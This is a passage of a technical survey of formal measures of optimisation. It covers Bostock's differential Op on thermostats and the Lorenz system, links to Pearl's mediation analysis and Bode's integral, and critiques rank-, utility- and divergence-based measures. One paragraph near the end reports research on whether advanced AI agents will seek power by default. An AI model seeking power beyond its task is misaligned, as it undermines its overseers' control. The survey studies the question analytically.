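### A thermostat with a limited furnace

A real thermostat can't supply unlimited heat. In Bostock's second model, the room's temperature changes at a maximum rate p when it is more than θ degrees from the target. Within θ degrees, the rate is proportional to the distance from the target. With p = 1, θ = 1 and a target of 25, the temperature changes by one degree per unit of time until it is between 24 and 26 degrees, and then approaches 25 more and more slowly.

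Op stays at zero while the room is outside the band, even though the furnace is working hardest then, because a furnace at full power can't respond to an extra degree of cold. A room that starts at 15 and one that starts at 14 both warm by one degree per unit of time, so they stay one degree apart. This constant heating doesn't affect the derivative. The difference starts to shrink only when a room enters the band.

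Bostock then fixed the time at 10 and varied the starting temperature. The score is positive if the room reaches the band in time, and highest if it starts inside the band. Ignoring the small delay in the thermostat, a room that starts in the band scores pt/θ, which is 10 nats here. A room that starts five degrees from the target takes four units of time to reach the band, so it has six left and scores 6 nats. A room that starts more than 11 degrees from the target scores zero.

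Bostock got a single figure for the whole thermostat by integrating 1 − Comp, the fraction of the nudge that the thermostat removes, over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. The table compares his results with the integral of Op, calculated here without the delay.

| θ | p | Bostock's integral of 1 − Comp, in degrees | 2pt | Integral of Op, in nats × degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.961 | 20 | 120 |
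| 0.5 | 1 | 19.611 | 20 | 220 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.980 | 10 | 35 |

The integral of 1 − Comp is close to 2pt in each row. Freezing the thermostat preserves any difference in starting temperature, so Comp is the rate at which the final temperature varies with the starting one. Integrating Comp over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 gives the difference between the final temperatures of the coldest and hottest rooms. After 10 units of time at full power, the coldest room is at 15 and the hottest at 35. The thermostat has narrowed a 40-degree range to 20 degrees, and the integral of 1 − Comp is the 20 degrees it removed.

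By this argument, θ shouldn't matter as long as both extreme rooms are still outside the band. The 19.611 is probably lower because of how the simulation sampled the starting temperatures. In contrast, the integral of Op nearly doubles when θ is halved, because it keeps growing as the thermostat shrinks differences that are already too small to notice.

Comparing the range of temperatures at the start with the range at the end would be simpler, but Bostock had two objections. The comparison assumes that a degree at the start is equivalent to a degree at the end, which is natural for temperatures but not for systems in which P and F are different kinds of quantity. It also goes wrong for systems that converge by themselves. When water runs down a plughole, for example, any object nearby would seem to be squeezing the water. Comparing the real system with the frozen one avoids the second problem,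 because the water converges in both.

The integral also has weaknesses. It is measured in degrees, so unlike Op it depends on the units of P. Overshoot can also raise it too far. In the running example 1 − Comp equals k, so an agent with k = 2 would score twice as much as one that cancels the disturbance perfectly. The thermostat's delay was too short for this to matter in Bostock's simulation.

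### The Lorenz system

The next test had no agent in it. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection:

da/dt = σ(b − a)

db/dt = a(ρ − c) − b

dc/dt = ab − βc

Bostock used σ = 10 and β = 8/3. (His post swaps a and b in the first equation, but with the resulting sign the variables would not settle down as they do in his plots.) When ρ is below 1, all three variables approach zero from any starting point. When ρ is above about 24.74, the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting points grow until the two histories no longer resemble each other.

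With ρ = 0.8, Bostock treated the variable a as the agent and the starting value of b as the disturbance. Both b and c approached zero, but Op was negative for both. He considered this important because a measure of convergence alone would have been positive. He also said the mathematics was hard to interpret.

Near the resting point, an increase in b pulls a upwards, and a higher a pushes b up at 0.8 times a's own size. If a is frozen, a nudge to b decays as e^(−t), and less than 1% is left after five units of time. If a responds, the nudge decays only as about e^(−0.18t), and 37% is left. That is 54 times as much as with a frozen, so Op is about −4.0 nats. So a delays b's return to zero but doesn't prevent it. Flint's definition would count this system as optimising, but the negative Op shows that a isn't responsible for the return.

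Nudging the starting value of c briefly gave the difference in the outcome opposite signs with a responding and with a frozen. This made the ratio negative and its logarithm complex. Bostock's written definition avoids this by taking the absolute value of the ratio, so his plots presumably left it out. A negative ratio only means that the response has overshot, like an agent in the running example with k above 1. Even with the absolute value, a difference has to pass through zero to change sign. At that moment Op goes to infinity if the zero is in the responding version, or to minus infinity if it is in the frozen one, so a single reading taken nearby is worthless.

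At ρ = 28, in the chaotic range, the differences were huge and fluctuated wildly, with a trend towards negative Op in most cases. The trend follows from the equations. With a frozen, any nudge to b and c dies out at a rate of at least 1 per unit of time, because the terms through which b and c affect each other cancel. When a responds, it makes the system chaotic, and small nudges grow at a rate of about 0.9, the usual figure for this system. Op should therefore fall by at least 1.9 nats per unit of time on average.

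Bostock also tried counting a as the agent only up to time 10. In the frozen version, a keeps its actual values until then and can respond afterwards. After time 10, the nudge grows at the same rate in both versions, so the ratio between them should stop drifting. Bostock took the results as a good sign, reasoning that an agent with limited time to act should do only limited damage.

A computer can't nudge a variable by an infinitely small amount, and in a chaotic system even a very small nudge grows large. Bostock compared nudges of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ in a short simulation, and 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ in a longer one, and described the agreement as "mostly fine". At a growth rate of 0.9, a nudge of 10⁻⁵ reaches the size of the system's own swings in about 15 units of time. After that, the nudged and original runs are unrelated, and the difference between them no longer approximates a derivative.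 Making the nudge ten times smaller delays this by only about 2.5 units of time. The derivatives still exist at any finite time, but nudging can estimate them only over short periods.

### Direct and total effects

Long before Bostock, statisticians and social scientists were comparing what happens when a variable responds with what happens when it is frozen. In mediation analysis, they separate the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl extended this to models with any kind of equation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the total effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else responds as usual, and the natural direct effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps its original value.

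If P is the cause, A the mediator and F the outcome, the first is the change in F with the agent responding, and the second is the change with the agent frozen. So, for a very small change in P,

Op = −ln | total effect / natural direct effect |.

This identification is worked here. Mediation analysts mostly report differences between effects, not ratios.

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) includes a linear case in which the cause has a direct effect β on the outcome and an effect α on the mediator, and the mediator has an effect γ on the outcome, so the total effect is β + αγ. In the running example β and γ are 1 and α is −0.8, so the direct effect is 1, the total effect is 0.2, and Op is ln 5 as before. The article uses the word "freezing" for keeping a substance in each patient's blood at its current level so that it can't respond to a stimulus.

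Pearl's work also contains a counterpart to the null action, the controlled direct effect, which holds the mediator at a level that the researcher chooses, the same for everyone. It equals the natural direct effect in linear models, but may not in others. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its level without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If the researcher gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is not zero. With aspirin as the agent, the frozen effect is zero and Op would be minus infinity, because the whole benefit depends on the patient taking aspirin in response to the drug.

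A high score proves little about agency, because Op detects compensation, which can happen by accident. Another of Pearl's examples shows this. People suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill directly causes ten extra cases in some population and prevents eight by reducing pregnancies. The total effect is then two extra cases, so pregnancy gets a score of 1.6 nats, the same as the agent in the running example. Nobody would say that pregnancy is trying to keep the number of blood clots steady.

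Mediation analysis also helps to explain why the definition uses derivatives. For larger changes the answer can depend on the direction of the change. Pearl gives figures for an educational programme that improves exam results partly by getting students to do more homework:

| | Success rate with homework | Success rate without | Share who do homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
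| Without the programme | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Introducing the programme raises the overall success rate from 0.24 to 0.70, a total effect of 0.46. If homework had stayed as it was, the rise would have been 0.32. The ratio is 1.44, which gives −0.36 nats in the formula for Op, so homework amplifies the effect of the programme. Abolishing the programme once it is in place lowers the success rate by 0.46 if homework falls too, and by 0.425 if homework stays at its higher level. The ratio is then 1.08 and the score is only −0.08 nats. Both scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. They become the same for very small changes in smooth systems, because a smooth function is almost linear over a small enough range. Op avoids the discrepancy by using derivatives, but loses information about large changes as a result.

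To measure a natural direct effect in people, researchers would have to observe the same person both with and without the treatment, while holding the mediator at the level it would have without the treatment. Even a randomised experiment can't do this with two separate groups. Much of Pearl's work on the subject sets out extra assumptions under which data from groups are enough. Op has the same problem in any system that can't be run twice. In a simulation, the programmer can avoid it by repeating the run with A frozen. A neural network's activations also form a causal graph that can be rerun this way, and Bostock hoped to apply Op to them.

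### The sensitivity function and Bode's integral

Control engineers have an even closer relative of Comp, called the sensitivity function. The loop gain L of a feedback system is the size of the correction that comes back round the loop for each unit of error in the output. Adding a disturbance to the output then changes it by

S = 1/(1 + L)

units for each unit of disturbance. If the controller's action were frozen, the output would change by the full unit. S is therefore the same ratio as Comp, and Op is −ln|S|. In the cruise control, each mph of shortfall brings a correction of 100 mph, so L is 100 and S is 1/101.

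L is a plain number only if the controller and the car react instantly. In real systems a correction takes time, so L and S depend on how fast the disturbance varies. Engineers describe this dependence using a sinusoidal disturbance of frequency ω. In a stable linear system, the output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with |S(ω)| times the amplitude it would have had with the controller frozen. Op therefore has a separate value for each frequency. S(ω) is a complex number because the output can also be out of step with the disturbance. The complex logarithms that surprised Bostock therefore have a standard meaning here: the real part of ln S gives the change in size, and the imaginary part gives the shift in timing.

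In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that a feedback system can't have a small |S| at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give his result as

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

Since Op is −ln|S|, the total Op over all frequencies is zero. If the controller reduces disturbances in one frequency range, it must amplify them in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

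The result assumes that the system is linear, that its behaviour does not change over time, and that it is stable with the controller working. L must be a ratio of two polynomials. The roots of the denominator are the poles of L, which describe how the parts of the loop behave without feedback, and the roots of the numerator are its zeros. L must have at least two more poles than zeros, so the loop responds less and less as disturbances get faster, with L falling at least as quickly as 1/ω². No pole may have a positive real part, because such a pole represents a deviation that grows without feedback, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a fingertip.

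If there are unstable poles, the integral is π times the sum of their real parts instead of zero, so the total Op is negative. The controller has to use some of its effort to stabilise the system, and overall it must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them.

Bostock's thermostat never made anything worse while k was small, which seems to break the rule. In its continuous version, where the thermostat reacts without delay, L has one pole and no zeros and falls only as 1/ω, too slowly for Bode's condition. A more general formula that Emami-Naeini and de Roover quote covers this case and gives an integral of −πk/2, so the total Op is positive and grows with k. This ideal thermostat reduces disturbances at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover also found that, when the parts of the loop are stable by themselves, the integral depends only on how much faster the system is with feedback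 than without it. Feedback in the ideal thermostat makes a room that would otherwise never return to 25 degrees return at rate k, and the integral measures this gain in speed.

A real furnace and sensor take time to react. Each delay adds poles, so the trade-off returns in practice. It already appears in Bostock's simulation, where the thermostat acts on a reading one step old. In a model that moves in steps, the corresponding integral runs only up to the fastest frequency the steps can represent, and for this thermostat it is exactly zero for any k between 0 and 1. The table, calculated here from his equations, gives the size of a sinusoidal swing in the room's temperature relative to its size with the thermostat frozen.

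| Length of one swing, in steps | k = 0.01 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 1.01 | 1.31 |

The weak thermostat amplifies swings that last between about 3 and 109 steps, but never by more than 1.4%. The stronger one nearly eliminates slow swings but makes nine-step swings 31% larger. So the thermostat may well have slightly amplified the sinusoid that Bostock added, depending on the sinusoid's frequency, while Op for the starting temperature kept rising.

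In principle, a controller can spread the amplification so thinly over very high frequencies that it does no harm. According to Emami-Naeini and de Roover, this requires a controller that responds over an excessively wide range of frequencies, and it is rarely practical. It is impossible if L has a zero with a positive real part, as happens in systems that first move the wrong way when corrected. The integral then gives less and less weight to higher frequencies, so amplification there can't offset reductions at lower frequencies. Systems are hardest to control when such a zero lies close to an unstable pole.

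The choice of P matters because of this trade-off. A house loses heat to weather that changes over hours and days, so its owner won't mind if the thermostat slightly amplifies variations that last a minute. In a building where people open and close the doors every few minutes, the weaker thermostat might keep the temperature steadier. Adding up Op over all frequencies would not help to choose between the two thermostats, since both totals are zero.

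## Measures that refer to a target: ranks, utilities and divergence from a default

Op measures only how much the disturbance still affects the outcome, not where the outcome ends up. Yudkowsky's rank-based optimisation power instead depends only on how good the outcome is, so a given outcome gets the same score whether or not the agent responded to anything.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

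Yudkowsky proposed the measure in October 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It starts from a ranking of all the possible outcomes. The score is the fraction of them that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, converted into bits:

OP = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of outcomes).

If there are eight outcomes and the agent reaches the second best, the fraction is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst zero. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the fractions are often tiny. Someone rearranging the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

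Counting outcomes makes the score depend on how someone lists them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the absurd example of a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and "a zillion" in which they break in different ways. With that list, anyone who prefers the laws of physics to hold gets an excellent score for doing nothing.

The usual remedy is to weight the outcomes by a default distribution p, which gives their probabilities if the agent does not act or takes a stated default action:

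OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x).

A score of 2 bits now means that the chance of doing at least this well by default was one in four.

A heater that always adds 4 degrees shows how much this measure differs from Op. Suppose the temperature without the heater is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and warmer is better. On an average day the heater brings the room to 14 degrees. The default probability of 14 degrees or more is 2.3%, so the heater scores 5.5 bits. Its Op is zero, because it adds 4 degrees whatever the weather. If colder were better, the same outcome would score only 0.03 bits.

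In the running example, suppose outcomes closer to zero are better and the default holds A at zero, which gives F a standard deviation of 10.

| P | F with the response | Rank score with the response | Rank score with A held at 0 | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.97 bits | 3.65 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 2 | 2.66 bits | 0.55 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 20 | 4 | 1.69 bits | 0.07 bits | 2.32 bits |

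The agent follows the same rule in every row, but its rank score is highest when the disturbance is small and there is little to correct. An outcome can score 3.65 bits by chance even without the agent's response.

### Averaging over uncertain results

An action may have several possible results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score it by averaging the scores of those results, using their probabilities pₐ under the action:

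OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) OP(x).

One might expect an action that changes nothing to average zero, but it doesn't. In this case pₐ is the same as p. Let r be the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurs. If the outcomes are continuous and there are no ties, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, since an outcome in the best tenth occurs a tenth of the time, and so on. The average score is therefore

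∫₀¹ −ln r dr = 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

This holds for any continuous default distribution and any ranking without ties. The average is lower with only a few possible outcomes, at 1.09 bits for eight equally likely ones and 0.5 bits for two. An action averages zero bits only if it is certain to produce the worst outcome.

A positive average is therefore no evidence that an action helps. If warmer is better, an air conditioner that always removes 4 degrees still averages 0.14 bits. The heater averages 6.1 bits over all days, but it would average 1.44 even if unplugged. Subtracting the average score for inaction gives a better figure, which is negative for the air conditioner. In the running example, the agent averages 2.48 nats with its response, 1.48 more than without it, which is close to its Op of 1.61.

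The average also has a simple interpretation, derived here. If an agent draws n outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best, it scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats on average. So the agent in the running example does about as well as taking the best of six random draws, and the heater does about as well as taking the best of 38.

Single scores are even harder to interpret. An agent that does nothing will score 2 bits or more a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky suggested that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a common mistake with p-values. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimiser compared with without one. If every optimiser in the area were strong enough to score at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser,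 even though the chance of doing that well by default is only 1 in 1,024. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, went further and argued that Yudkowsky had merely restated how Bayesian inference works for any hypothesis and applied it to a vague one.

### The world or the observer

If the default probabilities come from an observer's beliefs, the score may depend more on the observer than on the agent. Garrett Baker raised this problem under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. It seemed to him that learning how an agent works would then make its results count as less optimised. An optimisation algorithm would then no longer count as one if the observer had written it and so knew where it would end up.

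Alex Altair, who has been developing a theory of optimisation based on Yudkowsky's idea, replied that the probabilities are those an observer would assign if there were no optimiser. An observer who learns that there is one is no longer surprised when it succeeds, but that doesn't make it objectively less of an optimiser. Baker answered that nothing would then be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. He added that nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair said the bits measure optimisation but don't define it. A system optimises when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how far it moves, much as length measures an object's size without defining what an object is.

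Another participant replied that length seems to be a property of the object itself, while optimisation power depends on somebody's probabilities. They also argued that choosing the default distribution is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to assign the right default probability in each place, we already need to know what makes getting one hard.

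The best defence of the measure used the example of a robot that tidies a room. If its owner thinks the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. These bits measure the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the robot, not the owner's uncertainty about the robot. They increase as the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. People who object to reasoning about imaginary worlds can make the comparison by experiment, setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once.

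This answers Baker's worry that the score would shrink to zero, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. In the running example, someone who knows that P is 10 also knows that F would be 10 by default. Outcomes of 2 and 9.99 then both have infinite optimisation power, because nothing as good as either could have happened by default. The score can only be zero or infinite, so it cannot distinguish good agents from better ones. The measure therefore needs some uncertainty about P, which conflicts with Bostock's condition that optimisation should make sense in a fully deterministic universe.

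A causal model removes part of the dispute, because the default distribution of F can be calculated once the modeller has chosen a distribution for P and a replacement for A's equation. Two people with the same model will agree on that default, but they may still disagree about the model. For example, the distribution of P might come from weather records, which are as objective as any measurement, or from one person's guess.

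Altair would prefer a foundation that doesn't depend on beliefs. He suggested Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever the observer believes. He thought a system might count as objectively optimised when this length falls, but he was still working on the mathematics.

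### From ranks to utilities

An outcome can be rare without being hard to achieve. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one reader compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, which asks how to set a formula's variables to true or false so that the formula is true. No known method solves large cases efficiently in general. Yet a task of each kind can have the same chance of being solved by guessing, so a pocket calculator could score as many bits as a machine that solves large satisfiability problems efficiently, which may be impossible in practice. Computing resources affect the score indirectly, since an agent that runs out of time gets a poor outcome. But the score is for one outcome of one task, so it can't show how the agent would do on harder tasks.

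A solution can be much rarer than another without being much better. The post where that discussion took place notes that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. One response was that the small difference reflects the task, which leaves little room for improvement. Even so, anyone deciding whether to worry about the AI would want to know how much better its solution was.

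A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider an agent that reaches the second best of three outcomes. They would give it more credit if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but with equal default probabilities, the rank score is 0.58 bits in both cases.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number. The standard justification for using one is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some such function. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice the same, so the theorem fixes the function only up to a change of scale, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A measure of optimisation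 shouldn't depend on which of these scales is used.

One attempt in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts utility from the worst outcome upwards and asks what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OP(x) = −log₂ [Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(worst)) for y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum for all y].

The units and constants cancel, but the score now depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that adding a terrible but impossible outcome to the list can make the score arbitrarily low.

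The formula is sensitive to such an outcome, but our own calculation shows the opposite effect. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores log₂(19/10), or 0.93 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, every possible outcome is about 1,000 above the worst, so they all have nearly equal weight and the score rises to 1.58 bits. This is almost exactly the rank score, so the differences in utility between the possible outcomes barely affect the score.

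The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. The second best of three outcomes scores zero however good it is, because the only outcome below it is the worst, which contributes nothing to either sum. If we add an impossible outcome with utility −10 to avoid this, reaching the middle outcome scores lower when its utility is higher, with 0.33 bits at a utility of 9 and 0.40 bits at a utility of 1.

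A commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If the status quo means the default expected utility, the sum in the denominator is zero.

### Why description length gives no natural unit

John Wentworth, another researcher in this field, seemed to have found a way of expressing utility in bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he defines optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code gives short descriptions to good outcomes and long ones to bad outcomes. To construct it, we turn the utilities into probabilities,

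q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y),

and give each outcome a description of −log₂ q(x) bits. This length equals a constant minus u(x), so the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest expected description.

The equivalence is exact, but each bit is one unit of utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best outcome's description is 2 bits shorter than the worst's. Multiplying the utilities by ten leaves every preference unchanged but increases the difference to 20 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that this is not a useful way to measure optimisation in bits.

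One reader thought the scale of utility might be meaningful in real systems, which may choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The scale would then reflect how large a difference between options must be to affect a system's behaviour. Another reader asked how anyone would find that scale, but nobody answered.

### Seven conditions and an impossibility result

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure that compares a default distribution p with the distribution pₐ under an action, given a utility function u:

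1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u cause only small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of theirs.
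7. The measure should be interesting and not weird. It should offer insights that are hard to get from utilities alone, and it shouldn't depend on things like an impossible worst outcome.

The first six leave very little choice. By convex-linearity, an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes, as entropy is an average of the information in individual events. By strict monotonicity, these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the outcome scores are just the original utilities on another scale. The fourth condition puts the zero at the default expected utility. So

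OP = c × (expected utility under the action − expected utility by default),

where c is a positive number that may depend on p and u. The measure is expected utility gained, in some unit, and this is hardly a new insight.

The seventh condition is informal, so this doesn't prove that no measure can meet all seven. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it moderately strong evidence, since a clever choice of c might still be interesting. In their example, 1/c is the utility of one fixed outcome minus the utility of another, so it is negative for anyone who prefers the second. Dividing by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes avoids this, but again makes the score depend on an impossible worst outcome.

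Taken literally, the conditions also contradict each other in one case. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number must leave the score unchanged, however small the number is. But if that number shrinks to zero, the agent becomes indifferent between all outcomes and its score must be zero, so a nonzero score would jump. Continuity can therefore apply only to agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

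Two suggestions from the comments on the first post have the form that the result allows. One divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The other divides it by the largest possible gain. In the running example, if utility is minus the distance from zero, the agent gains 1.06 standard deviations, or 80% of the largest possible gain. These figures are clear and useful, even if they aren't a theory of optimisation. The commenter who proposed them recommended giving up on bits when using utilities.

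The alternative is to drop a condition. The rank-based measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. For example, if three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, reaching the middle one for certain scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the best and the worst scores 0.79, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3. Altair proposed a measure in 2012 that amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility. It is undefined when the default expected utility is zero, but otherwise fails only the third condition. An increase from 100 to 200 scores 1, but if we add 1,000 to every utility, the same improvement scores 0.09.

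One reader questioned the fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose someone who wants to maximise their income could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. To the reader, it wasn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimisation. The reply was that this is reasonable if the measure is about difficulty, but that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. These aims lead to different measures, and the conditions are meant for one that credits only useful optimisation.

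MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to study sequences of actions. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and a similar requirement seems natural for optimisation, but rank-based scores don't always add up. In an example constructed for this report, an agent carries out two independent tasks, each with eight equally likely results worth 0 to 7 points, and gets 6 points in both. Each task scores 2 bits. If the agent cares about the total, 6 of the 64 combinations are worth at least 12 points, so the pair scores 3.4 bits, less than the 4 bits for the two tasks scored separately.

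### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, also a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that is not convex-linear. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. If the agent made larger changes than it needed to reach that utility, the excess does not count.

The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

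D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)),

which is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when outcomes actually follow p. It is zero when the two are the same, but D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ, so the order matters. *Optimisation Measures* puts the default first: for improvements, the score is the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The table applies both orders to the tidying robot, with different chances of success.

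| Chance that the robot tidies the room | Average rank score | D(default‖achieved), as published | D(achieved‖default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 bits | 1.0 bits | 4.5 bits |
| 99% | 10.9 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.8 bits |
| 100% | 11 bits | infinite | 11 bits |

The published order gives perfect reliability an infinite score, because someone certain of a tidy room would be infinitely surprised by an untidy one. Reversing the order makes the score for certain success equal to the rank score.

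An unbounded utility causes worse trouble. Suppose utility is the temperature in degrees, and the heater raises its mean from 10 to 14. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of about four million degrees to the default would give the same expected utility. With the published order, this disturbance is only about a millionth of a nat, and it would be even smaller for rarer and hotter days. The smallest disturbance is therefore zero for any finite improvement. The post assumes a finite number of outcomes, which rules out this exact case, but one impossible outcome with an enormous utility is enough to push the score for a modest improvement close to zero. The same kind of odd result counted against measuring from the worst outcome.

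Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence helps here too. Giving any probability to an outcome that is impossible by default then makes the divergence infinite, and moving probability to very unlikely outcomes increases it a lot. The heater scores 2 nats, by the formula (shift in the mean)² ÷ (2 × variance). But this score depends on extreme temperatures being very rare by default. If utility has a heavy-tailed default distribution, such as a lognormal one, slightly raising the chance of huge values again adds almost nothing to the divergence, and the score returns to zero.

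For actions that make things worse, the published measure is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the default level. *Optimisation Measures* claims that the combined measure is strictly monotonic, but the following counterexample contradicts this. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 10 and the default expected utility is 6. One action gives 5 for certain, and another gives 10 with probability 48% and 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 4.8. Getting back to 6 takes a disturbance of 0.32 bits from the first and 0.04 bits from the second. The actions therefore score −0.32 and −0.04, so the one with the lower expected utility gets the better score. A variant in the post's footnotes, which measures the disturbance needed to do as badly as the agent did, would avoid this problem.

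The idea of penalising departures from a reference distribution predates Garrabrant's proposal. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) uses it to describe decision-makers with limited resources, who trade higher utility against the penalty for deviating from the reference. When the penalty is zero, they maximise expected utility as usual. Garrabrant's proposal involves the same trade-off, but fixes the utility and minimises the penalty.

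### Doing without utilities

Altair thinks the search for a utility-based measure confuses optimisation with agency. An agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results, such as a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better, so it needs to know how much better one outcome is than the other. Optimisation only requires the state to move up an ordering. Gradient descent, for example, goes downhill without weighing gambles. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on the Dovetail wiki, takes the same approach and requires only a consistent ranking in which one of any two different states is above the other.

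*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of states gives too little information even to compare optimisers. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which did better. A deterministic system involves no such gamble, but ranks at different times still can't be averaged, so someone has to choose when to measure the state. The post quotes a comment by Altair, who says he never averages over time because only the later state matters.

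Yudkowsky's measure can compare the two agents because it turns each rank into a number. As the post points out, maximising that number is maximising a reward, which reintroduces values. These values come from the default distribution, not from anyone's preferences, so changing the default can reverse which agent scores higher even when the preferences and the agents' behaviour stay the same. If the default is eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 1.9. If the default probabilities of the top four states are instead 10%, 1%, 50% and 10%, the first averages 2.0 bits and the second 2.9.

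The objection is weaker if the purpose is only to describe what happened. A single outcome has a definite place in the ordering, and Yudkowsky's score for it has a clear meaning once someone has stated the default. The score is misleading as a guide to choosing between uncertain actions, but expected utility already serves that purpose. MacDermott and colleagues later turned from measuring optimisation to measuring goal-directedness.

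Recent work on power also raises the need to specify a target. Some researchers worry that advanced AI agents will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, which suggests that we could rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises the claim that agents will seek power in decision theory and finds some truth in it. But an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantial information about its final goals, so the claim may be of limited use for predicting what the agent will do.

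## From one history to a distribution of starting conditions

Op is calculated for one history at a time, so its value can differ for each P. When we know only the distribution of P, we could average Op over that distribution to get a single figure for the agent. Bostock's *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* instead compares how spread out F is with and without the agent's response. Only P is random here, and P still determines A and F exactly.

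### Splitting P in two

Bostock gives P a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because F = 0.2P, F has mean 0.2μ and standard deviation 0.2σ, which is 2 when σ is 10.

The baseline needs an agent that doesn't depend on P. Bostock felt that simply picking a value for A would be cheating, so he replaces P with two independent copies that have the same distribution. P' affects the outcome directly, and P'' is what the agent responds to:

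A' = −0.8P''

F' = P' + A'

The agent behaves as usual, but it is now correcting for a disturbance that isn't there, much like the decorrelated thermostat of 2022. F' has the same mean as F, since μ − 0.8μ = 0.2μ, and a standard deviation of 12.8, as in the earlier decorrelated baseline.

Both distributions are normal, so their entropies differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations:

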